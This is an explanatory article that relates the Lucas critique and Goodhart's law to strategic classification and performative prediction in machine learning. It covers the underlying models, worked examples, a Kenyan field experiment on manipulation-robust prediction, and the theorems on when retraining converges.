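# Strategic classification and performative prediction as machine-learning versions of the Lucas critique

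## The Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and the fixed-data assumption of machine learning

Strategic classification and performative prediction are areas of machine-learning theory about models whose use changes the behaviour they predict. Strategic classification deals with people who alter their data to get a better decision. Performative prediction deals more generally with models whose use changes the data on which their accuracy depends. Economists met the same problem in the 1970s. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the American macroeconomist Robert Lucas argued that equations fitted to past behaviour cannot show what a new policy will do, because people behave differently under the new policy. Goodhart's law began as a similar remark about monetary policy that the British economist Charles Goodhart had made in 1975. Three machine-learning papers, one published in 2016 and two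 in 2020, formulated the problem mathematically for classifiers and predictive models.

### The fixed-distribution assumption

In supervised learning, an algorithm learns a rule from examples with known answers. A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan starts with its past loans. For each past borrower, it has features, such as income, debts and late payments, and a label, which records whether the borrower repaid. A classifier is a function that takes the features and returns a guess at the label. When the bank uses that guess to decide whether to lend, the classifier serves as a decision rule. A loss function assigns a number to each guess, in the simplest case 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.

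Training is then a search. In the standard procedure, as *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes it, the analyst specifies a set of permissible functions and looks for the one that best fits the available data. Write D for the probability distribution that generates the pairs of features x and label y. The analyst would like the function f with the lowest expected loss,

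E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The analyst does not observe D, so they minimise the average loss on a sample instead of the expected loss under D. The two are close when the sample is large enough and the set of functions is not too rich.

All of this assumes that the people the finished classifier is used on come from the same D. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015, in print 2016) states this assumption in its first sentence and then describes how it can fail. When the data in use differ from the training data, there is a distribution shift, and a larger sample from the old distribution does not fix it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) likewise argues that a high score on a benchmark, a fixed test set on which developers compare models, shows low error on the distribution behind the test set but cannot show how the model will do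 on a different one.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. This is reasonable when the shift has an outside cause, such as a recession, and conditions then stay stable for a while. It is less obviously reasonable when the decision rule itself causes the shift. If applicants learn what the bank rewards and act on it, each new version of the rule changes the data again. Macroeconomists had worked through a version of this problem forty years earlier.

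### Lucas on policy evaluation

The target of Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was the family of large statistical models with which economists of the time compared economic policies. He wrote their common framework as one equation:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) stands for outside forces, including policy variables such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. The parameters θ describe behaviour, for instance how much of an extra pound of income households spend. The econometrician chooses the form of F in advance and estimates θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put a new path of x into the equation and calculate the resulting path of y.

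The procedure works only if θ stays fixed when x changes, and Lucas denied that it would. F and θ summarise the decisions of households and firms, which do the best they can given their expectations about the future, including future policy. Holding θ fixed under every possible policy therefore assumes that people's expectations stay the same even when the things they are trying to predict change. Lucas reduced the argument to a "single syllogism": an econometric model is made up of people's optimal decision rules, those rules vary with the environment in which people decide, and so a change of policy changes the model.

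Better estimates would not help, because in Lucas's argument the true structure itself changes with the policy. Even an econometrician who knew the old θ exactly would mispredict the effects of the new policy. Lucas allowed that forecasters who constantly refitted their equations could track the next few quarters well, but he held that their simulations of new policies still gave no useful information about the effects of those policies.

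Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. The major models of the day implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had argued that the gain would disappear once workers came to expect the inflation. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) observes that Lucas restated their argument as a case of a more general principle.

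Lucas's version has suppliers of a single good in many separate markets. Each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. If its own price has risen relative to others, it pays to produce more. If all prices have risen together, nothing real has changed and there is no reason to. The supplier has to guess which of the two has happened, and its best guess of the general price level is a weighted average (all prices are in logarithms):

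guess = (1 − w) × own price + w × expected price level, with w = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

In the formula τ² is the variance of local price differences and σ² the variance of the general price level around its expected value. Where general inflation is steady and local prices jump about, w is close to 1, and the supplier treats a high price as good news about its own market. Suppliers raise output above normal by β times the gap between their own price and their guess. Averaged over all markets, the local differences cancel, which leaves

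output = normal output + wβ × (price level − expected price level).

Now let prices rise by π per period on average, with some noise, and let suppliers know this. The expected price level is last period's level plus π, and the equation becomes

output = normal output + wβ × inflation − wβπ.

An econometrician with data from years in which π and σ² stayed constant will find a stable upward-sloping line between inflation and output, with slope wβ. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and average inflation has been 2 percent. The fitted line is then output = normal output + 0.5 × inflation − 1, in percent. A government that treats this line as a fixed trade-off and moves to 6 percent inflation will expect output to be 2 percent above normal every year. But once suppliers expect 6 percent inflation, the constant moves from −1 to −3, and the gain is zero. The slope can change too. If the new policy also makes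 inflation more erratic, σ² rises and suppliers attribute more of any price rise to general inflation, so w falls and the line becomes flatter.

Lucas used a second example, the investment tax credit, to show that the error can be large. The credit lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their tax. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects by implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to end a slump offers the credit for a short time so that firms will bring their purchases forward. Firms have an extra reason to buy during that time, because equipment bought at a discount this year will be worth the full price next year. With a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the desired stock of capital about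 seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. He added that a more realistic treatment of delays in investment would probably lower the figure somewhat.

Lucas argued against relying on θ to move slowly enough that the old equation stays roughly right for a few quarters after a policy change. First, some changes are immediate. For example, households spend a larger share of their remaining income as soon as a government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge. Second, slow changes still count against the policy, even if they arrive after the period anyone has forecast.

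His remedy was to treat policy as a rule with parameters λ, and to let behaviour depend on them:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t)) and y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t)),

where η(t) is a disturbance to policy. The economist's task is then to estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a fixed θ. In the Phillips-curve example the function is already to hand. The parameter β reflects tastes and technology, such as how easily producers can store goods or shift work from one year to another, and Lucas expected it to be reasonably stable. The slope and the constant follow from β together with τ², σ² and π, the last two of which depend on policy. Economists call a relationship that survives a change of policy structural, or policy-invariant, and they call the model of individual decisions from which they derive the response of the whole economy its microfoundations.

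The remedy can predict people's responses only if they and the forecaster agree on what the policy is, a condition that matters later for classifiers. If the authorities change course without announcement or pattern, people find out gradually and unsystematically, and θ(λ) is of little use. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". *Predictive economics* (2025), a review of machine learning in economics, still counts the critique among the limits of forecasting models, particularly where people adapt strategically.

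### Goodhart's sentence and its later forms

Goodhart's remark came out of British experience. The UK monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the paper that Goodhart reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management* looks back on a troublesome few years. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short encyclopedia-style entry by Goodhart, explains that central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could account for some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

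At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Charles Goodhart proposed the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant it as a humorous aside and was surprised when others took it seriously.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* connects this line with examination results, and Hardt and colleagues quote the law in similar wording. Strathern's sentence describes a different failure from Goodhart's. In Goodhart's case, the money supply was still a good measure of money, but its relationship with national income broke down. Strathern describes a number that stops reflecting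 the quality it stands for, as when students prepare for the examination and learn little of the subject. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note how far readings of the law have spread from the original and distinguish several mechanisms that now share its name.

Goodhart contrasted his law with the Lucas critique, writing that the law rested on "some limited empirical observation" and had no deeper analysis behind it. The law contains the core of the critique, since people under a control usually have a reason to adjust to it, but he thought it somewhat more general because the authorities respond to targets too. Officials who want to report success may change their own conduct, or ignore manipulation of the figures when they notice it. The law doesn't explain when a regularity will collapse, how far, or what would survive. Steele (1999) goes a little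 way towards an explanation in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, arguing that the regularities are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Lucas's model goes much further, deriving the collapse from individual decisions, predicting its size, and specifying what a usable model would have to contain.

### The empirical dispute

The critique quickly became part of economists' training, but the evidence for it is thinner than its standing suggests. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and sorted them by type, citation context and the evidence they offered. They found "virtually no evidence" that supported the critique.

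They also illustrated how to refute the critique, with a test of super exogeneity. If an equation explains how much money people hold by income, prices and interest rates, Lucas's critique implies that its coefficients should change when a policy change alters how interest rates behave. The econometrician looks for a period in which the explanatory variables clearly began to behave differently and checks whether the coefficients stayed constant through it. If they did, the critique does not apply to that equation. Ericsson and Irons ran the test on British money demand, the same kind of relationship whose failures had prompted Goodhart's remark, and reported a refutation. They wrote that numerous other studies had refuted the critique for other relationships. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some apparent support in the literature, but this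 support disappeared once the analysis discounted models with a questionable specification.

The main reply is that the super-exogeneity test has low power. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, built an artificial economy in which the critique holds and has sizeable effects, and found that the test failed to detect it in small samples. Macroeconomic samples are usually small, so the many studies that found nothing are weaker evidence against the critique than they appear.

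Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, took the sceptical side on different grounds. He agreed that econometric models break down, but blamed unforeseen shifts in the average levels of economic variables rather than changes in people's decision rules. Sensible people in such an unstable world would use simple, robust forecasting rules, which need not change when policy does. Yet one of his simulations gives some support to the Lucas critique. He generated 120 periods of data from a two-variable model and, halfway through, reversed the sign of almost every coefficient that governs how the variables react to their own past. Standard tests for a break detected it less than a quarter of the time, even when given its date. Hendry warned that policy advice from a model fitted across such a break would mislead. If changes in people's reactions are that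 hard to detect, the lack of published evidence for them does not settle whether they occur.

Some evidence also counts against Lucas's remedy. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, compared how well models built on optimising, forward-looking behaviour and older models that extrapolate from the past held up when monetary policy changed. Some of the forward-looking models were less stable than the backward-looking ones, which also fitted the data better. Deriving a relationship from individual decisions makes it policy-invariant only if people decide in roughly the way the model assumes.

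## Strategic Classification (2016): people change their features to pass the test

Hardt and colleagues treated classifiers much as Lucas had treated economic policy. They modeled what people want and how hard it is for them to change their features, so that they could work out people's response to a rule before anyone published it. In their opening example, a school chooses pupils by the number of books in their homes, which correlates strongly with success at school. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread ones.

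### The game between Jury and Contestant

The model is a game with two players. Jury, who stands for the school, publishes a classifier f that gives every possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant stands for the applicants. An applicant starts with features x, knows f, and can change x to y at a price c(x, y), which the cost function sets. Contestant's best response is

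Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y).

Jury's payoff is the probability that the decision after the change agrees with the correct label before it:

Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)].

Here h is the true classifier, which Jury wants to match. Because h applies to the original x, applicants can't change their correct label by changing their features. Every change therefore counts as gaming. Later critics rejected this assumption because some changes are real improvements.

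Acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2 for the applicant. An applicant whom f already accepts does not move. A rejected applicant finds the y that f accepts with the lowest cost of moving, and moves there if that cost is less than 2.

Jury commits to f before applicants respond, which makes this a Stackelberg game. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the best rule Jury can choose, given how applicants will respond to it. In the idealised version, Jury knows h, the distribution of applicants and the cost function. In the realistic version, Jury knows the cost function but has only a sample of applicants with correct labels. Brückner and Scheffer used a Stackelberg game for spam filtering in 2011, but they defined the equilibrium on the training sample. Hardt and colleagues defined it on the whole population, so they had to prove that a rule learned from a sample would also work on everyone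 else.

"Strategic Classification" doesn't give a price for the books, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If admission is worth 2 to a family and each book costs 0.05, the family will buy fewer than 40 books to get in. Suppose the school wants homes with more than 100 books. If it announces that as the requirement, a family with 62 books buys 39 and passes, so the school admits every home that started with 62 or more. If it instead requires at least 140, it admits exactly the homes it wants, because a family with 101 books buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 100 would need 40, which cost as much as admission is worth.

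Deserving families who start with between 101 and 139 books have to buy more to be admitted, and the family with 101 spends 1.95, nearly the whole value of admission. This spending doesn't lower Jury's payoff, which counts only correct decisions.

The bar of 140 also depends on every family paying the same price per book. A family that pays 0.02 can buy 99 books and pass if it starts with 41, while a family that pays 0.10 can buy only 19 and fails if it starts with 120. The cost function can vary with the features that Jury sees, but two families with the same features always face the same costs.

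### Why one threshold is enough

Finding the best f looks hard, because Jury could accept any combination of features at all. The main theorem of Hardt and colleagues shows that it is easy when the cost function is separable, meaning that it has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the books example, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.05 times the number of books. The cost of a move is then the price of the additional books, and giving books away is free. The definition also requires that everyone have some option that costs nothing.

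For any classifier f, however complicated, let s be the lowest value of c₂ among the points that f accepts. An applicant can get in for less than 2 exactly when s − c₁(x) is below 2, that is, when c₁(x) is above s − 2. Since f affects who gets in only through s, Jury can replace it with the simple rule "accept if c₂ is at least s" and admit the same people. In the book example, a bar of 140 books gives s = 7, and s − 2 is 5, the value of 100 books.

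What remains is a search for one number. Algorithm 1, as Hardt and colleagues call it, works as follows:

1. For each applicant in the sample, compute c₁(x), and take as a candidate for s the highest available value of c₂ that this applicant could reach at a cost of at most 2.
2. For each candidate, count how often the correct labels disagree with the prediction that people with c₁(x) above s − 2 will get in.
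3. Publish the threshold with the fewest disagreements.

With a large enough sample, the resulting accuracy is very probably within any chosen margin of the best Jury could achieve against applicants who respond. This holds even if h is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, because Jury only has to learn where to put the threshold.

The best achievable accuracy may still be poor. With several features, the simplest separable cost is linear. It multiplies each change by its unit cost, adds the results, and charges the applicant the total if it is positive. An applicant can then offset an increase in one feature with a decrease in another, as if a family could sell its piano to pay for books, so the published rule scores people only on the cost-weighted total of their features. The data determine only the cut-off, while the weights come from the cost function. A feature that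 predicts the outcome well but costs nothing to change therefore gets no weight, and errors in the assumed costs carry over to the weights.

Many plausible cost functions are not separable. Under a separable cost function, the difference between the cost of moving to 2 and the cost of moving to 1 is the same from every starting point where both costs are positive. Squared distance is not separable, because that difference is 3 for someone who starts at 0 and 2 for someone who starts at 0.5. Hardt and colleagues extended their algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of several separable functions. Any cost function on a finite population can be written this way, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions needed.

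Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury's problem is computationally hard for general costs. Suppose the cost function is a metric, so that a move costs the same in both directions and a detour never costs less than the direct route. Computing Jury's best accuracy to within 1/nᵏ, where n is the size of the population and k is any positive constant, is then NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. In the proof, every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and only the cheaper one is worth making. Accepting one point lets in everyone within 1.5 of it, suitable or not, so Jury has to choose points whose combined neighbourhoods contain the right people. A fast method for this choice would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, quickly. More data would not help, because the problem stays hard even when Jury knows everyone's correct label. But the margin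 in the theorem shrinks as the population grows, so a fast method might still exist for a fixed margin such as one percent.

### The Apontador spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tried their algorithm on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where people recommend places. They kept the 15 of 60 recorded features that best separated spam from the rest, and set the costs by hand to reflect the income a spammer loses by changing a message. Removing a web link is costly because the link is often the purpose of the message, while adding words costs almost nothing. Features that are costly to raise, such as the number of followers, got a coefficient of 1, those costly to lower got −1, and those cheap to change got 0.1. The paper calls these values "rather arbitrary".

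The researchers compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that adds up weighted features and applies a cut-off. To avoid favouring their own method, they gave it the wrong cost function. The simulated spammers faced a cost that mixed the linear one with squared distance, which is not separable, while the algorithm used a purely linear cost with random errors in the coefficients. The researchers also varied how far spammers were willing to move. Their algorithm beat the SVM even when spammers moved only a little and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate.

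A hybrid that mixed the SVM's weights into the assumed costs often did better still. It weighted features partly by how well they predicted spam and partly by how hard they were to change.

The researchers simulated the gaming by taking the recorded reviews and calculating the best response to each classifier under a cost function they had made up. The experiment therefore tests what happens when Jury gets the costs wrong, but it still assumes that every spammer knows the rule and responds perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) later criticised the assumption of perfect responses.

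### What the model owes to Goodhart and Lucas

Hardt and colleagues name Goodhart's law in their abstract. Their introduction quotes a paraphrase of the law and describes gaming as one of its consequences. They cite no paper by Goodhart, and they don't mention Lucas.

Yet the method is much closer to Lucas's. From Goodhart's law, the school could predict that its count of books would stop working, but it could not work out the figure of 140. In strategic classification, the cost function stays fixed, as tastes and technology did in Lucas's Phillips-curve example, and the classifier f takes the place of the policy. Jury publishes f, which meets Lucas's condition that the public know the policy. Hardt and colleagues assumed publication because classifiers leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and regulations sometimes require disclosure.

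*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a regression fitted to unmanipulated data, after which people manipulate their inputs at a cost. Its correction evaluates each candidate set of coefficients on the inputs people would choose in response, as Jury does with a classifier. This gives Goodhart's law the kind of derivation from individual decisions that Goodhart himself had said it lacked. But like the 2016 paper, it assumes the costs are known, and neither paper could show that real people's responses follow such a cost function.

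### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard it is for people to change their features, then tested the resulting rules on people with money at stake. They modelled their experiment on digital credit, in which lenders grant small loans by phone after an algorithm analyses how the applicant uses the phone. Borrowers have good reason to learn such rules. In a 2015 case, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

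In their version, the decision is a sum of money instead of acceptance or rejection. The rule pays a person a fixed amount plus β for each unit of a behaviour x, and the cost of departing from one's natural behaviour rises with the square of the change. With a single behaviour and a cost parameter C, the best response is

new x = natural x + β/C.

Unlike a standard regression, which fits β to people's natural behaviour, the strategy-robust rule fits β to the behaviour that β itself will produce. Squared distance does not meet Hardt and colleagues' definition of a separable cost, so Björkegren and colleagues are wrong to describe their quadratic costs as separable in that sense.

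If C is the same for everyone, everyone's x shifts by the same amount, and changing the fixed payment corrects for it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, notes that gaming then leaves accuracy intact, although people may still waste a good deal of effort on it. Gaming reduces accuracy when C differs between people, as when families pay different prices for books.

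The 2025 version includes a simulation whose parameters Björkegren and colleagues chose to make the harm large. One behaviour predicts the outcome well but is easy to fake, and a random half of the population finds faking ten times as hard as the other half does. The standard regression has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people respond. Refitting it after each round of responses does not help, because the rule swings between high and low weights on the easily faked behaviour, and its error is still above 1,000 after a thousand rounds. The strategy-robust rule has an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 in use.

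In the experiment, 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In the first stage, participants received random weekly offers, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Their responses were used to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Text messages were very easy to manipulate. The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per action produces roughly 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls.

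In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for instance, a high earner or highly intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either a standard rule, fitted by LASSO regression, or a strategy-robust one, and randomised whether participants saw the formula. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule cut this to 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls.

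The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a person received and what their true characteristic warranted. When participants saw the formula, the error averaged $4.64 under the standard rules and $4.13 under the robust ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was smaller ($3.68 against $3.48) and could easily be chance. Disclosing the standard rules raised their error by 23 percent. With the robust rules disclosed, the error was 9.3 percent higher than under the undisclosed standard rules.

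This is good evidence that anticipating gaming helps, but more mixed evidence for the model of behaviour. In the first stage, people's responses were roughly proportional to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, though they reacted less to penalties than to rewards. In the second stage, when participants saw the formula, about three-quarters of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, but only 17 percent of all the estimated changes both did so and were statistically significant. The model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so gaming did far less damage than perfect best responses would have.

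The model also had to include differences between people that the rule-maker could not observe. Without them, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed nobody would respond. The researchers set the size of these differences partly by rule of thumb. A cost function that is identical for everyone with the same features, as in the 2016 game, would have left out much of what made the robust rules work.

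The study gives some support to setting costs by hand, as Hardt and colleagues did for spam. The researchers asked 171 people, including PhDs in related fields and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated only weakly with the measured ones, at 0.30. According to the online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), the answers implied that an outgoing call was about 1.4 times as hard to manipulate as a text, while the measured ratio was about 14. Even so, in simulations, the guessed costs achieved most of the improvement that the measured costs did for the income rule, but none of it for the intelligence rule.

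### Audits

Lenders check payslips and tax offices inspect returns, but the 2016 model gives Jury no tool except the classifier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, argue that this omission changes the model's predictions. Earlier papers had added inspections or fines. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the institution choose a separate detection rate for each feature, along with a penalty, so that

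price of a fake = cost of making it + probability of detection × loss if caught.

In their example, inflating stated assets lowers a rejected loan applicant's utility by 0.2, inflating income by 0.3, and earning a credential by 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so detection reduces the value of the outcome by 2. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, the expected losses from the two lies are 0.3 and 0.4, both less than the credential's 0.6, so the applicant lies about assets. At 40 percent, the expected losses are 1.0 and 1.1, so the applicant earns the credential. With enough checking, a lender can keep using a feature that predicts well but is easy to fake, whereas the 2016 approach would reduce its weight or drop it.

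For any one audit policy, a modeller could get the same behaviour by adding the expected penalty to the cost function c(x, y). But the cost function would then change whenever the institution changed its audits, so costs measured under one policy would give wrong predictions under another. Lucas's critique would then apply to the cost function, which the model holds fixed.

The argument is theoretical and still assumes that applicants know the detection rates exactly and best-respond to them. More auditing is not always better, because audits sometimes flag honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, because applicants respond only to the product of the detection rate and the loss if caught. Audits also work only against false claims, but gaming as Hardt and colleagues define it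 is neither dishonest nor against the rules. A family that fills its attic with books to pass the test does own the books it reports, so an audit would find nothing false.

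## Performative Prediction (2020): the deployed model changes its own data

Using a model can change its data even if nobody alters their features to pass a test. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation app that predicts light traffic on a road may send enough drivers there to block it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) treated all such cases together in *Performative Prediction*. They assumed only that each model leads to some distribution of data, without modeling individuals or their costs, and studied what happens when the model's owner keeps retraining it.

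The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an act instead of describing one. Similarly, a performative prediction changes what it predicts.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a credit score. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

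PR(θ) = E[loss(z; θ)], with z = (x, y) drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary learning D is fixed, but here changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to test them, so "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them returns the same model.

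Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The actual probability of heads is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback from the prediction. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, an analyst whose data predate the feedback (θ = 0) will fit θ = μ = 0.2. Deploying that model makes the coin more biased, and the best fit to the new data is μ + εθ = 0.24. Repeated retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable point μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The performative risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

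| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when x = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions match the coin's actual probabilities exactly. The optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias, but this makes the coin less random, which lowers the loss by more than the error raises it. Retraining the optimal model once would give 0.267, and further retraining would move it towards 0.25.

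The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the 2020 paper, distinguishes learning, or fitting the current data better, from steering, or moving the data to where they are easier to predict. In the coin example, the optimal model has a higher loss than the stable one on the stable model's data (0.1944 against 0.1875), but the coin's response to the optimal model lowers that model's loss to 0.1833. Steering is not always good for the people concerned, since a platform can also lower its risk by pushing its customers' consumption towards whatever suits its own objectives.

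### When retraining converges

Retraining does not always converge. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when θ is above 1/2 and 1 when it is below. A congestion forecast that every driver acts on would behave like this. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so the retrained model predicts 0. The outcome is then 1, and the predictions alternate forever. No stable point exists, although a constant prediction close to 1/2 would have about a quarter of the squared error of these alternating predictions.

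The trouble is that a tiny change of θ around 1/2 reverses the outcome. To rule this out, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map is ε-sensitive:

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

They measure the distance between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Their main theorem also needs two properties of the loss function. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward in θ at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ. It must also be smooth, which means that its gradient with respect to θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ. If

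ε < γ/β,

then retraining converges to a unique stable point from any start.

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, which changes the gradient of the loss by at most εβd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the models that best fit the two sets of data are then at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the gap by at most that factor. In the coin example the factor is 0.2, and the distance to the stable point falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

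Perdomo and colleagues show by counterexample that the theorem fails if any one of the three conditions is dropped. The need for strong convexity is surprising because in ordinary learning it mostly affects how fast training converges. If the loss is linear in θ, the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range, and a small change in the data can move it to the other end. Retraining can then alternate between the two ends forever, however weak the feedback.

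The theorem assumes that the owner sees the whole distribution D(θ) after each deployment. With finite samples, the guarantee in the 2020 paper requires both an ε below half the earlier limit and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a much less demanding later result, in which the owner updates the model after every data point and the model still converges whenever ε is below γ/β.

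A second theorem bounds the distance between any stable point and any optimal point. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, that distance is at most 2Lε/γ. The bound can be loose. In the coin example it is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083.

### Strategic classification as a special case

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. D(θ) is the distribution that results from drawing people from the original population and replacing their features with their best response to the model, while leaving their outcomes unchanged. The performatively optimal model is then the Stackelberg equilibrium of the 2016 game. A stable model, by contrast, is where a decision-maker ends up by repeatedly retraining without anticipating how people will respond.

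The example of the school that counts books shows how far apart they can be. Suppose families are spread evenly over the relevant numbers of books, and the school later learns which pupils were suitable. It starts with a bar of 101 books, and every family with 62 to 101 books reports exactly 101. Most of these families are unsuitable, so the school does better on these data with a bar of 102, and the next year families pile up there. The bar rises one book at a time until it reaches 120. The families reporting 120 then have between 81 and 120 books, half of them are suitable, and no other bar does better on the school's own data. The school would make no mistakes with a bar of 140, the Stackelberg equilibrium.

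The convergence theorem doesn't cover this example, because a count of wrong decisions is neither smooth nor strongly convex. For losses that meet the theorem's conditions, Perdomo and colleagues were the first to prove that retraining can handle strategic behaviour and ends close to the equilibrium.

They tried this out in a simulation of credit scoring, with records of 18,357 people from a public dataset, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features. The simulated applicants could change three of them: their use of existing credit, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. With quadratic costs, the best response was

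new x = old x − εθ,

so a larger ε means cheaper changes. This is the same form of response that Björkegren and colleagues assumed in Kenya.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. The theorem's condition, ε < γ/β, was stricter than necessary. Of the four values of ε in the main experiment (0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000), only the smallest met it. In a version with two features, retraining still converged at ε = 25, although γ/β can never exceed 1, and it oscillated at ε = 100.

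Like Hardt and colleagues with spam, the researchers computed people's responses from a formula instead of observing them. They gave everyone the same ε, which left out differences in how hard it is for people to game the model. In the Kenyan study, gaming reduced accuracy because of those differences. In a run with ε = 80, accuracy stayed close to 70 percent throughout.

### The comparison with Lucas's equation

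Lucas's remedy was to estimate a function θ(λ) that shows how people's behaviour, θ, depends on policy, λ. The distribution map D(θ) serves the same purpose in performative prediction, where θ is instead the policy and D is the response to it. Both functions have to stay fixed while the policy changes. For D, this means that the same model must produce the same data whenever its owner deploys it, which fails if people learn from earlier versions of the model.

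Lucas wanted economists to derive the response, θ(λ), from tastes and technology, so that they could work out a policy's effects before anyone tried it. Perdomo and colleagues instead treat the response, D, as unknown, and a model's owner sees D(θ) only for the models already deployed.

This limits what one can conclude from a model's stability. To check that a model is stable, its owner collects data under it, fits the best model to those data and sees whether the new model does better on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data from a stable model never give its owner a reason to change it. Checking that a model is optimal is much harder because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, one has to compare it with every other model, each on the data that it would produce. Lucas raised the same problem about untried policies, and the data from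 a stable model do not solve it.

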